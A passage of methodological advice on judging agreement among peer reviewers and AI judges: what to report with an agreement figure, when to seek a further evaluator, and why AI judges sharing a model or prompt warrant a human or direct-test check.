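An editor could summarize the reviews of the drug trial by saying that two of the three reviewers recommended rejection before discussion, that they gave no common reason, and that the appendix confirms one fatal objection. This summary is far more useful than the average score of 5.7.

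Someone who publishes an agreement figure for many papers or AI answers should report several things with it:

- the scoring scale, how often evaluators used each grade and how much agreement chance alone would produce
- agreement on each criterion, as well as on the overall score
- reason overlap for pairs with equal scores and for other pairs, with the definition of a point, the matching rule and the formula
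- whether the evaluators saw one another's work, or used the same model or prompt
- how often the evaluators were right, if there is a way to check

Whether to bring in another evaluator depends on why the first ones differ. If one serious objection would decide the outcome and the editor can't verify it, the editor should send it to a specialist and ask only about that objection, because another general review might never mention it. The editor should do the same if two reviewers give reasons that can't both be true.

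A case also deserves another review when reasonable ways of combining the existing reviews give different answers, as they did for the drug trial. The exception is when reviewers accept the same facts and disagree only about how to weigh them, because another review can't settle that disagreement.

When AI judges all agree on an important decision, the next evaluator should be a person with relevant expertise or a program that can test the claim directly, rather than another model with the same instructions.
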